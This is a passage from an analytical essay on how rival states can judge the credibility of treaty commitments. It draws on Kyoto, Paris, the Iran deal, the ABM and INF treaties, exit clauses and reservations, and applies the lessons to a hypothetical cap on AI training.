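The states that ratified and stayed did much better. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than their targets allowed. Those nine overshot by about 1% in total and covered the excess with allowances and other credits, so all 36 complied.

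Much of this success had little to do with the treaty. The members beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist states whose industries had collapsed in the 1990s. Australia also met its target, but the target allowed its emissions to grow. Comparing western Europe with the United States is more informative, although the American population grew by about a quarter between 1990 and 2010 while western Europe's grew by less than a tenth, and European governments had wanted deeper cuts from the start. The figures are good evidence that signing without ratifying did not hold down American emissions, but weaker evidence that ratifying held down emissions elsewhere.

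Canada ratified the protocol, which should have made it a more reliable partner than the United States. But Jean Chrétien's government had no firm plan for meeting the target, and emissions kept rising. Ratifying was politically much easier for Chrétien than it would have been for Clinton, because a Canadian cabinet can ratify a treaty on its own authority. Chrétien's did so in December 2002 over the protests of Alberta, the main oil-producing province. The House of Commons had voted in favour, though the law did not require a vote.

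Stephen Harper, who had once called Kyoto a "socialist scheme", became prime minister in 2006 without a majority in parliament. In 2007 the opposition parties passed an act requiring his government to plan for compliance. A federal judge held the next year that the courts could not enforce the act, and parliament repealed it in 2012, after Harper had won a majority. An implementing law is therefore a weaker guarantee when the government carrying it out never wanted it.

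In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period Canada's target covered. A country that missed its target had to make up each tonne of the shortfall with 1.3 tonnes later, but Canada left before anyone could apply that penalty. A government that treated ratification as proof of commitment would have misjudged Canada more than the United States, which had at least given warning.

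### How a weak hand at home helps a negotiator

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another. A country's win-set, in his terms, is the set of agreements that could win approval at home. Two countries can reach an agreement that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

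Suppose A and B are dividing up a burden, and B's legislature insists that A take at least 20% of it. If A's legislature would accept any share up to 60%, the two could settle anywhere from 20% to 60%, with a midpoint of 40%. If A's legislature would accept no more than 30%, the midpoint falls to 25%, so A's negotiator gets better terms by pointing to difficult legislators. Thomas Schelling made the general point in the 1950s that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. But if A's legislature would accept only 10%, no share would satisfy both legislatures, and no agreement could be ratified.

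Kyoto was close to this last case. The Senate would not accept a treaty unless it set limits on developing countries, which those countries refused. The Byrd-Hagel vote should have given American negotiators a strong excuse for refusing to concede more, but after proposing to return emissions to the 1990 level, they accepted a target 7% below it. Schelling's argument works only if the negotiator cannot agree to more. Clinton could sign without the Senate, so the vote constrained him only after the negotiations, when the treaty needed Senate approval.

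The same weakness can empty a signature of meaning. The costs in the earlier condition for a signal, cₛ < b < cᵢ, now arise only if the legislature approves the treaty. If the chance of that is q, signing separates sincere leaders from insincere ones when

q·cₛ < b < q·cᵢ

Suppose either leader gains 3 from signing, and a sincere leader loses 2 if the agreement is ratified while an insincere one loses 10. The sincere leader always signs. The insincere leader also signs unless q, the chance of ratification, is above 30%. If a hostile legislature keeps q at 5%, the expected loss from signing is 0.1 for the sincere leader and 0.5 for the insincere one, so even a leader who would hate to keep the promise can safely sign it, and B learns nothing from the signature.

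B can still judge a leader's sincerity by what the leader does to improve the odds of ratification. Submitting the treaty, bargaining with persuadable senators and drafting the necessary laws all take effort that an insincere leader would rather avoid. On Kyoto, Clinton sought offers from developing countries but never risked a Senate vote. At a hearing in 2000, senators complained that the treaty had not reached them almost three years after negotiations ended, and one called it "meaningless in the United States" without their support (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Senate Hearing 106-808*).

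B should also be careful about accepting the excuse that a leader could not get a promise approved at home. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from voluntary defection, where a leader breaks a promise by choice. Leaders have an obvious reason to present voluntary defection as involuntary. An American excuse is fairly easy to check because the Senate votes in public, but a claim about hidden opponents in Beijing or Moscow is much harder to assess.

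### Paris: in, out, in and out again

Barack Obama's negotiators avoided Clinton's problem by writing an agreement that did not need Senate approval. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a plan for its emissions, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. In the last hours of the talks, the Americans insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a binding target might have required a two-thirds Senate vote. Lawfare classes Paris as a sole executive agreement, which presidents can join or leave on their own authority, and they have since joined it twice and left it twice.

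| President | Step | American target |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined on September 3, 2016 | 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 |
| Trump | Announced exit in June 2017; out on November 4, 2020 | Abandoned |
| Biden | Back in on February 19, 2021 | 50–52% below 2005 by 2030; later 61–66% by 2035 |
| Trump | Gave notice on January 27, 2025; out a year later | Abandoned |

A party to the Paris Agreement cannot give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and must then wait another year before leaving. This kept the United States in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election. By 2025, the three years since the United States rejoined under Joe Biden had passed, so the second exit took only twelve months. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the United Nations' *United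 States of America* (2025), the depositary's notice of the second exit.

The waiting periods delayed the exits but preserved little of the promise, because the targets had never been binding. Biden did get the Inflation Reduction Act through Congress in 2022, without any Republican votes. The Harvard programme credits the act with moving projected 2030 emissions from about 30% to about 40% below 2005 levels. In July 2025, under Trump, Congress voted to end many of the act's clean energy tax credits early.

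Senate consent has not protected the parent treaty either. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention without opposition, but Trump gave notice of withdrawal on February 27, 2026, without asking senators. The exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so in December 2026 the United States is still formally a party. But it had already stopped acting like one. In 2025 it stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report, according to Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

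A future president might be able to rejoin the climate convention and the Paris Agreement quickly. Biniaz and Galbraith think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, in which case re-entry would take about four months, with 90 days for the convention and then 30 for Paris. The law professor Michael Gerrard told Inside Climate News that the question is unsettled (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). A bill to require a Senate vote for any re-entry reached the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2026, according to Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). Such a rule would make American membership rarer, but also a better sign of support in the Senate.

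Other governments reacted to the exits less than one might expect. By April 2025 no other country had left Paris. In 2018 the European Commission had announced that the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries outside the agreement, which gave countries some reason to stay, though evidently not enough to keep Trump in. The climate outlook did get worse. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme raised its projection of future warming, assuming countries keep their promises, by about 0.1°C and attributed the change to the American withdrawal (Naharnet, *US is a big reason for world losing ground*, 2026).

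### The Iran deal and the warning that came true

Unlike climate agreements, which require little of any one rival, the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 required a hostile state to give up equipment in exchange for an American president's promise. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), limit enrichment to 3.67% (bombs use about 90%) and admit more inspectors. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN would lift sanctions. Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties* reports that a speaker treated the deal as an executive agreement, but the State Department called its terms political commitments and told Congress that nobody had signed it.

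On March 9, 2015, while the talks were still going on, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders (Iran Watch, *Forty-Seven GOP Senators Send Open Letter to the Iranian Leadership*, 2015). The letter, which Senator Tom Cotton organised, said that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the senators would stay for years. It warned that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*).

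Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the senators' letter as a "propaganda ploy" and replied that revoking the deal would be "a blatant violation of international law" (Rome, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*, 2015). Both sides had a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) explains that a later UN Security Council resolution made at least some of the deal's provisions binding. But American law allowed the president to bring the sanctions back even if doing so broke international law. The senators wanted to wreck the talks and had reason to exaggerate, but their forecast was right, and a president of their own party soon held the power they described. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move towards rejecting the deal, two short of the number they needed.

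The deal took effect in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had removed the centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Over the next two years, the agency's inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and corrected this each time. On May 9, 2018, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

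Donald Trump had announced the American exit the day before. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and he pointed to documents Israel had obtained about Iran's earlier weapons work. These were mostly complaints about the bargain Obama had struck. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in leaving even a political agreement like this one, but Trump did not need Congress's votes to restore the sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, began to exceed them in mid-2019, and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021.

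Ronald Reagan had feared what the Soviet Union would build without SALT II's limits, whereas Trump expected renewed sanctions to force Iran into a better deal. Iran's compliance could not keep the United States in the nuclear deal once Trump believed he would gain more by leaving.

### The leader and the state

Neither Kyoto nor the Iran deal shows that the president who made the promise was lying. Clinton's officials openly said they would not submit Kyoto to the Senate, and Obama kept the Iran deal until he left office. Trump's exit gave Iran strong evidence about how long a promise from a president like Obama would last, but almost no evidence about whether Obama had been sincere.

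A rival can make a rough estimate of that from past handovers. Since Kyoto, a Republican has succeeded a Democrat in the White House three times, in 2001, 2017 and 2025, and each time the new president abandoned his predecessor's main climate commitment. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the rate, puts the chance of another such reversal after n reversals in n handovers at

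(n + 1)/(n + 2)

With n equal to 3, this is 80%. The figure is rough because it rests on only three cases, two of them Trump's. It also applies only to climate. Reagan kept most of SALT II's limits for more than five years, and Bush, who rejected Kyoto, continued Clinton's moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States does sometimes keep unratified promises, so B should ask how far apart Republicans and Democrats are on the subject of the promise. On AI, it should give what the opposition has said about a training cap as much weight as what the president has signed.

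People seem to distinguish a leader's reputation from a country's. In survey experiments that Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth published in 2018, respondents gave a leader's own record more weight when they thought the leader had a large say in decisions. By that logic, a promise a president makes alone should affect the president's reputation more than the country's.

Iran's negotiators came to doubt the United States as well as Trump. When Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, they demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden's officials could not give. In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end a war between their countries, with nuclear oversight still unresolved, as Liebergen reported in *US-Iran agreement signed; key issues remain unresolved as negotiations advance* (2026). According to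 AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Both sides could back out of these terms, since Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again and a president could let a waiver lapse. Fighting had marred the pledges by July, the Arms Control Association reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), and by December Trump was casting doubt on the talks (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

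## The ABM treaty: what ratification does not guarantee

Ratification does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. A rival might still decide to wait for it before relying on an American promise, because the United States abandoned Kyoto and the Iran deal after presidents had made those commitments without the Senate's consent. But the United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972. The treaty entered into force that October, and the United States stayed in it under six presidents. The seventh, George W. Bush, gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

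### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A missile defence can weaken that ability even if it is too small to stop a full attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise strike would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire back 100, enough to wreck most of the attacker's large cities. If the attacker has interceptors that can shoot down 80 warheads, only 20 get through, and a leader in a crisis might think that bearable. The same interceptors would stop only 80 of the 1,000 warheads in a first strike. They would therefore mostly help whichever side struck first, and the other side would have good reason to build more missiles to overwhelm them.

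The treaty therefore kept defences very small. Its text, held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed each country 100 interceptors within 150 kilometres of its capital. Each could also defend one field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol limited both countries to a single site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut that site in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side used its own satellites to check on the other, as it later did under SALT II.

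Ratification did help the treaty survive the 1980s. Ronald Reagan wanted a space-based missile defense, and in 1985 his officials announced a new interpretation of the treaty that would have let them test one. Senators objected that the Nixon administration had explained the treaty differently when it asked for their consent in 1972. Congress then withheld money for tests that the older interpretation prohibited. The 1972 vote had given senators influence over how the treaty was interpreted, but much less over whether the United States stayed in it.

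### Leaving by the rules

Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The notice had to describe those events. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that most treaties do not require a departing state to give a reason. Arms control treaties often require one, but they let the state decide whether its reason is sufficient. Russia could call the American reasons weak, but that would not have made the withdrawal invalid.

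According to the Arms Control Association, the notice of December 13, 2001 said that some states and other groups "are actively seeking to acquire weapons of mass destruction" and long-range missiles, and that some had recently shown they would use such weapons against the United States. The September 11 hijackers had used airliners in their attacks three months earlier. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001), Bush said that the treaty stopped the government from developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states.

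Bush had wanted to leave the treaty well before the September 11 attacks. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) quotes a speech from that May in which he said that no treaty barring the United States from "promising technology" for its defence was in its interests. PBS (2001) noted that the withdrawal announcement came just over a week after the third successful test of parts of the planned missile shield. The attacks made withdrawal easier to defend at home, but the progress of the technology explains the decision at least as well.

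Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop it, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The think tank CNAS (2026) still calls a president's power to end a Senate-approved treaty alone an unresolved question. In practice, a president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty but not to leave one, so a wider margin than the Senate's 88–2 vote would not have protected the ABM treaty any better.

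Russia's immediate response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (Putin, 2001), Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal and said the decision had not surprised him. He called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia already had missiles that could get through missile defences, and had had them for a long time. The White House welcomed his statement the same day in *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

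### What Russia gave up in return

Russia had already announced what it would do if the United States left the ABM treaty. START II, the 1993 arms treaty, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Those missiles make a crisis more dangerous because an attacker can destroy ten warheads in a silo with one or two of its own, which gives their owner a reason to fire them early. They were also the core of Russia's arsenal.

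The US Senate approved START II in 1996, but the Duma approved it only in April 2000, and with conditions. Russia would not complete ratification until the Senate had also approved a set of 1997 agreements defining the missile defences that the ABM treaty allowed. Russia could also leave START II if the United States left the ABM treaty. Bill Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, so START II never entered into force. On June 14, 2002, one day after the ABM treaty ended, Russia's foreign ministry declared that Russia's interim obligation under START II had also ended, and Russia kept its largest multiple-warhead missiles.

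The Duma's condition was believable because Russia would lose little by carrying it out. Many Russian officials disliked START II anyway, since replacing multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones would have been expensive. But the condition did not deter Bush, who no longer saw Russia as the main danger and was content to let it keep the missiles. A state can write its response to a rival's exit into its own ratification, but this will restrain the rival only if the rival wants to avoid that response.

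In May 2002, while the American withdrawal notice was still running, Bush and Putin signed another arms treaty in Moscow. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a range Bush had already promised in the withdrawal speech. The treaty was about two pages long, had no inspections of its own, and let either side leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. Russia was still willing to make agreements with the United States, but this one promised less and was easier to leave than the ABM treaty.

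### Whether an arms race followed

Defenders of the withdrawal argue that the United States kept its word, since it had promised to observe the limits unless it gave notice, which it did. They add that the consequences were much milder than critics had forecast. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, warned in *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty Threatens US and International Security* that leaving might provoke arms races, including one in space. Over the next decade, the United States and Russia instead cut their deployed strategic warheads by more than half.

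The American defence also stayed small. The United States left the treaty to build the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). By the end of 2017 the system had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty would still have forbidden the system, because it banned any defence of the whole country, however limited.

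Critics reply that weapons take decades to build, so a 2010 warhead count came too early. In March 2018 Putin presented new Russian weapons designed to get past missile defences. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed and entered service in December 2019. He said that Russia had worked on such weapons since the United States left the ABM treaty. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered plans for a shield over the entire United States, with interceptors in space. Russian planners in 2002 had reason to fear what might follow the first few dozen interceptors.

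Putin's account is convenient and only partly right. Soviet engineers began the research behind Avangard in the 1980s in response to Reagan's missile defence plans, while the treaty was in force. The withdrawal probably didn't create these programmes, but it gave Russia's military a strong argument for funding them and removed the limits on missile defence that would have made them less necessary. The critics were wrong about how quickly Russia would react but have a reasonable case about the direction of its response. Nobody can say how many of the weapons Russia would have built without the withdrawal.

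### The INF treaty: a breach before the exit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. American intelligence later dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s. Russia denied for years that the missile existed. When American officials named it in 2017 as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged it but said its range was just under the limit. Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. NATO's members sided with the United States on the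 9M729. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2.

American officials also complained that the INF treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of intermediate-range missiles, so the Russian breach may not have been the only reason the United States left. Both the INF and ABM treaties had been ratified, but a rival who treated ratification as a guarantee would have suffered more from Russia's breach of the first than from the American exit from the second. By the American account, Russia stayed in the INF treaty for about a decade while breaking it, and gained a missile that the United States had promised not to build. The United States left the ABM treaty openly and built nothing forbidden until the notice period had ended.

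### What an exit clause gives and takes away

Withdrawal clauses are common. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register, about 70% had one. Helfer compares them to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept stricter terms. But its partners cannot count on it to stay, and a state that fears its partner will soon leave has less reason to spend money on complying.

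*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* uses a theoretical model of trade agreements and reaches a more pessimistic result. If deeper cooperation makes a later exit more likely, governments do best to cooperate less from the start, but not so little that no government would want to leave. This result and Helfer's can both be right, because Helfer examines what an exit clause adds when states are already free to refuse the treaty, while the model shows how the risk of exit affects how much states commit to in a treaty. The Moscow treaty of 2002, which required little, looks like what the model predicts.

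Negotiators can adjust the bargain by changing how much notice a state must give before it withdraws. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) links the design of exit clauses to the problem a treaty has to solve. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for the argument that long notice can partly offset the temptation to free-ride on other states' efforts. A state that must keep complying for another year or two gains less by leaving on impulse.

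Notice also leaves time to bargain. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, and reports that states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump began to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. About half the states that did leave an organisation later came back. That is less reassuring for a treaty between two rivals, because the treaty ends when one of them leaves and cannot be rejoined.

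In arms treaties, the warning has been short compared with the speed of what came next.

| Treaty and departing state | Notice required | Exit | First step the treaty had forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, United States | 6 months | June 13, 2002 | Work on interceptor silos in Alaska, June 15, 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation, North Korea | 3 months | January 2003 (disputed) | Nuclear test, October 9, 2006 |
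| INF, United States | 6 months | August 2, 2019 | Cruise missile test, August 18, 2019 |

North Korea gave even less warning than its treaty required. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal with one day of the notice period left. When it resumed the withdrawal in January 2003, it said it needed to give only one more day's notice.

Whether a notice period is long enough depends on how fast each side can move. Let n be the notice, a the time the departing state needs after it ends to gain an advantage, and b the time its rival needs to catch up, starting from the day of the notice. The rival is behind for

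b − (n + a)

if that is more than zero. For Russia in 2001, b was close to zero, since it already had far more warheads than the planned defence could stop. Six months was ample, which helps explain Putin's calm.

A state would be more exposed if its rival withdrew from a cap on AI training. Suppose, with invented figures, that state A gives six months' notice and can finish an oversized training run three months after the notice ends. State B has not built the necessary data centres and needs 18 months from the notice to catch up, so it is behind for nine months. A can also shorten its own delay by using the notice period for work the treaty still permits, such as installing chips and preparing data. The INF treaty banned flight tests but not research, and the Pentagon prepared in a similar way before it ended.

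Cheating would be worse for B. If A started its run in secret and B found out only after a year, B would be behind for 12 + 18 − 3 = 27 months. An exit clause therefore helps B even though it limits A's promise, because it gives A a lawful alternative to cheating if its government changes its mind. But A will prefer that alternative only if B would probably catch it cheating.

### What leaving costs a state later

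Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Some withdrawals were routine updates, as when a state leaves an old labour convention on joining its replacement. The count excludes treaties between two states, such as the ABM treaty.

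Helfer expects an open, lawful exit to harm a state's reputation less than a breach, especially if circumstances have really changed. The exception is a state that takes a treaty's benefits and leaves before its own turn to perform, which other governments will see as little better than cheating. By this standard the ABM withdrawal was fairly mild, since both sides had restrained themselves for thirty years. A would fall under the exception if it left a training cap just after using B's restraint to catch up.

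Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested whether departing states pay at all. The data covered 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, and Schmidt concentrated on 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave while the others stayed. For each case, Schmidt counted how many treaties other states joined that the departing state already belonged to, before and after it left. The estimate compares the members it left behind (M) with similar states outside the treaty (N):

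effect = (M after − M before) − (N after − N before)

Subtracting the change among outsiders removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a general slowdown in treaty-making. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state than they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. Outsiders' behaviour did not change, and members did not begin pulling back in the two years before the exit, which counts against relations having already been souring.

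The penalty is real but small, and it may not apply to arms treaties between rivals. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt had to exclude two-party treaties because the records often do not show who ended them. Schmidt studied only one security case closely, France's 1966 departure from NATO's agreement on troops stationed abroad. France's allies joined fewer treaties with it until President Charles de Gaulle died in 1970, and were back to normal by 1972. They seem to have blamed de Gaulle more than France, but across all the cases a change of leader made little difference.

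Downs and Jones (2002) argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that such damage should stay narrow. In their view, a state has several reputations, so it can be known as reliable on trade and unreliable on the environment. When it breaks a promise, others should become warier only of agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. They were writing about breach, and a lawful exit should presumably do even less harm.

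Schmidt's results support them only in part. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties had little effect on economic and security cooperation. But after exits from economic and security treaties, the remaining members also cooperated less on other subjects. Direct experience also seems to matter, since only states that had themselves lost a treaty partner reacted.

Downs and Jones's test suggests that the ABM withdrawal is relevant to AI, because the test depends on the pressures an agreement faces, whatever its subject, though a strict reading of their work might suggest otherwise. The United States left the ABM treaty when a technology it had agreed to forgo began to look promising, and Russia seems to have broken the INF treaty for a missile it wanted. A cap on AI training would face the same pressure each time the models improved. Moscow was let down in the first case and Washington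 in the second, so both have reason to consider that experience when judging any cap the other ratifies.

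## Reservations and the Council of Europe convention on AI

A state that dislikes one part of a treaty can still ratify it with a reservation, which excludes or changes a term for that state alone. A rival must then work out what the state still owes and infer its plans from the reservation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI makes those plans harder to infer, because its drafters wrote the largest exceptions into the text, where they apply to every member.

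### How a reservation works

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties govern reservations. Under Article 19, which Corten and Klein's *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties* sets out, a state may make a reservation when it signs or ratifies a treaty unless the treaty forbids reservations, the treaty allows only specified reservations and this is not one of them, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state that makes a reservation when signing must confirm it when ratifying. Until then, a rival can treat the reservation mainly as a sign of which terms the state expects to refuse.

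Other parties can object to a reservation, but silence for twelve months normally counts as acceptance. An objection usually changes little. The treaty still applies between the two states, without the disputed term to the extent of the reservation, unless the objecting state says it wants no treaty relations with the other. The other parties can also rely on a reservation against the state that made it. If many states join a cap on AI training and state A reserves the right to exceed it in government laboratories, state B no longer owes A compliance with the cap in its own government laboratories, though it still owes this to the other parties. If A and B are the only parties, a change that A requests after signing is only a proposal to renegotiate.

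Rivals can learn a good deal from some reservations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined on the condition that the ban would no longer bind them against any enemy that broke it. This reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first, but rivals also knew that if they used gas first, these states would be free to retaliate with it.

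A declaration is supposed to explain a duty without reducing it. Under the International Law Commission's definitions, reproduced by the Right to Education Initiative, a statement that reduces a duty is a reservation "however phrased or named", even if it is labelled a declaration. According to a United Nations report, Humphrey Waldock, the expert consultant at the Vienna conference, warned that states usually chose declarations to avoid becoming "enmeshed in the network of the law on reservations".

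An exemption in the treaty's text applies to all parties, and none can object when another uses it. It also reveals less than a reservation, because no state has to publicly name the duty it wants to avoid. Governments join on the same terms however often they plan to use the exemption.

### Avoiding a duty or taking it seriously

Critics say a reservation lets a state get credit for joining a treaty while avoiding what it requires. Defenders reply that a state makes reservations when it has compared the treaty with its own law and intends to keep the terms it accepts. If the defenders are right, a rival should worry more about a government with a poor record that accepts every term without comment than about one that makes reservations.

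Eric Neumayer tested these views in 2007 by comparing the reservations and declarations states had attached to the main UN human rights treaties. He found that liberal democracies generally made more, whereas repressive governments should have made the most if reservations were mostly a means of evasion. This fits the defenders' view, but democracies may also have more to fear from a breach, since their courts and oppositions can hold them to a treaty. Daniel Hill's *Avoiding Obligation* (2016) similarly argued that governments use reservations to escape duties that go beyond their existing law, especially where domestic courts could enforce those duties.

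For a 2020 study, Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky recorded which paragraphs of the ten core human rights treaties each state had made reservations to, and how demanding each paragraph was. States were more likely to make reservations to strong, precise duties that required action at home. Unlike earlier studies, they found that neither a state's type of government nor its legal system explained the pattern of reservations by itself.

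This last result is the most useful to B, because it suggests that a reservation marks a clause A would find burdensome to keep. It is weaker evidence of whether A will keep the other clauses. All three studies are also about human rights, where a state gains little advantage over its rivals by breaking a promise. A state can gain more by breaking an arms treaty, and many arms treaties ban reservations altogether.

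How B should interpret a reservation by A depends on which governments expect to be punished for a breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of sincere governments would make a reservation to a difficult clause, but only 20% of insincere ones would, because the rest expect to break the clause unpunished. If B starts out 50% confident that A is sincere about the remaining terms, it should raise that to 75% if A makes the reservation and lower it to 33% if A ratifies without one. Now suppose inspectors would catch most breaches, so 80% of insincere governments would make the reservation too. B should then lower its confidence to 43% if A makes the reservation. In both cases, if A makes the reservation, B should expect no restraint from A on that clause.

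### Refusing an inspection under the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, does not allow reservations to its articles. It also gives each member an unusually strong right to request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not turn the inspectors away.

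The US Senate consented to the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. The implementing law that Congress passed in 1998 went further, letting the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the president decides that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

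A reservation allowing the president to refuse inspectors would have been forbidden. Putting that power in domestic law does not change what the United States owes other members, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. But it does affect what they should expect, because a president who refused inspectors would have Congress's permission to break the treaty, and American courts would have little reason to intervene. The implementing law therefore makes part of the treaty easier to break, although such laws normally do the opposite.

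It is less clear whether the law shows bad faith. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international inspection, so it kept the treaty's most expensive promise even though it had given itself an escape clause. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, Britain accused it of using Novichok, a nerve agent, against a former spy in Salisbury, which Russia denied. If Britain was right, the destruction of the declared stockpile was poor evidence that Russia had given up all its chemical weapons.

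American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a president would have refused. Other members could copy the American law, and the United States would then find it awkward to complain. If one rival ratified a cap on AI training with inspections, the other would have to read that rival's implementing law as carefully as the treaty.

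### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) text requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must cover areas such as transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain. Each party must also have a way to assess and reduce risks, including tests before a system's first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether some uses call for a ban.

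These duties leave governments a lot of room. In its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that "maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has. Measures may also be administrative or have no legal force, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. A state with decent privacy and discrimination laws could probably join without changing much. Its ratification would then be closer to the screening von Stein found at the International Monetary Fund than to a new constraint.

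Each party to the convention chooses its own independent overseers and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. The parties can meet and make non-binding recommendations. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and none may inspect another. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice, about half what the ABM treaty required.

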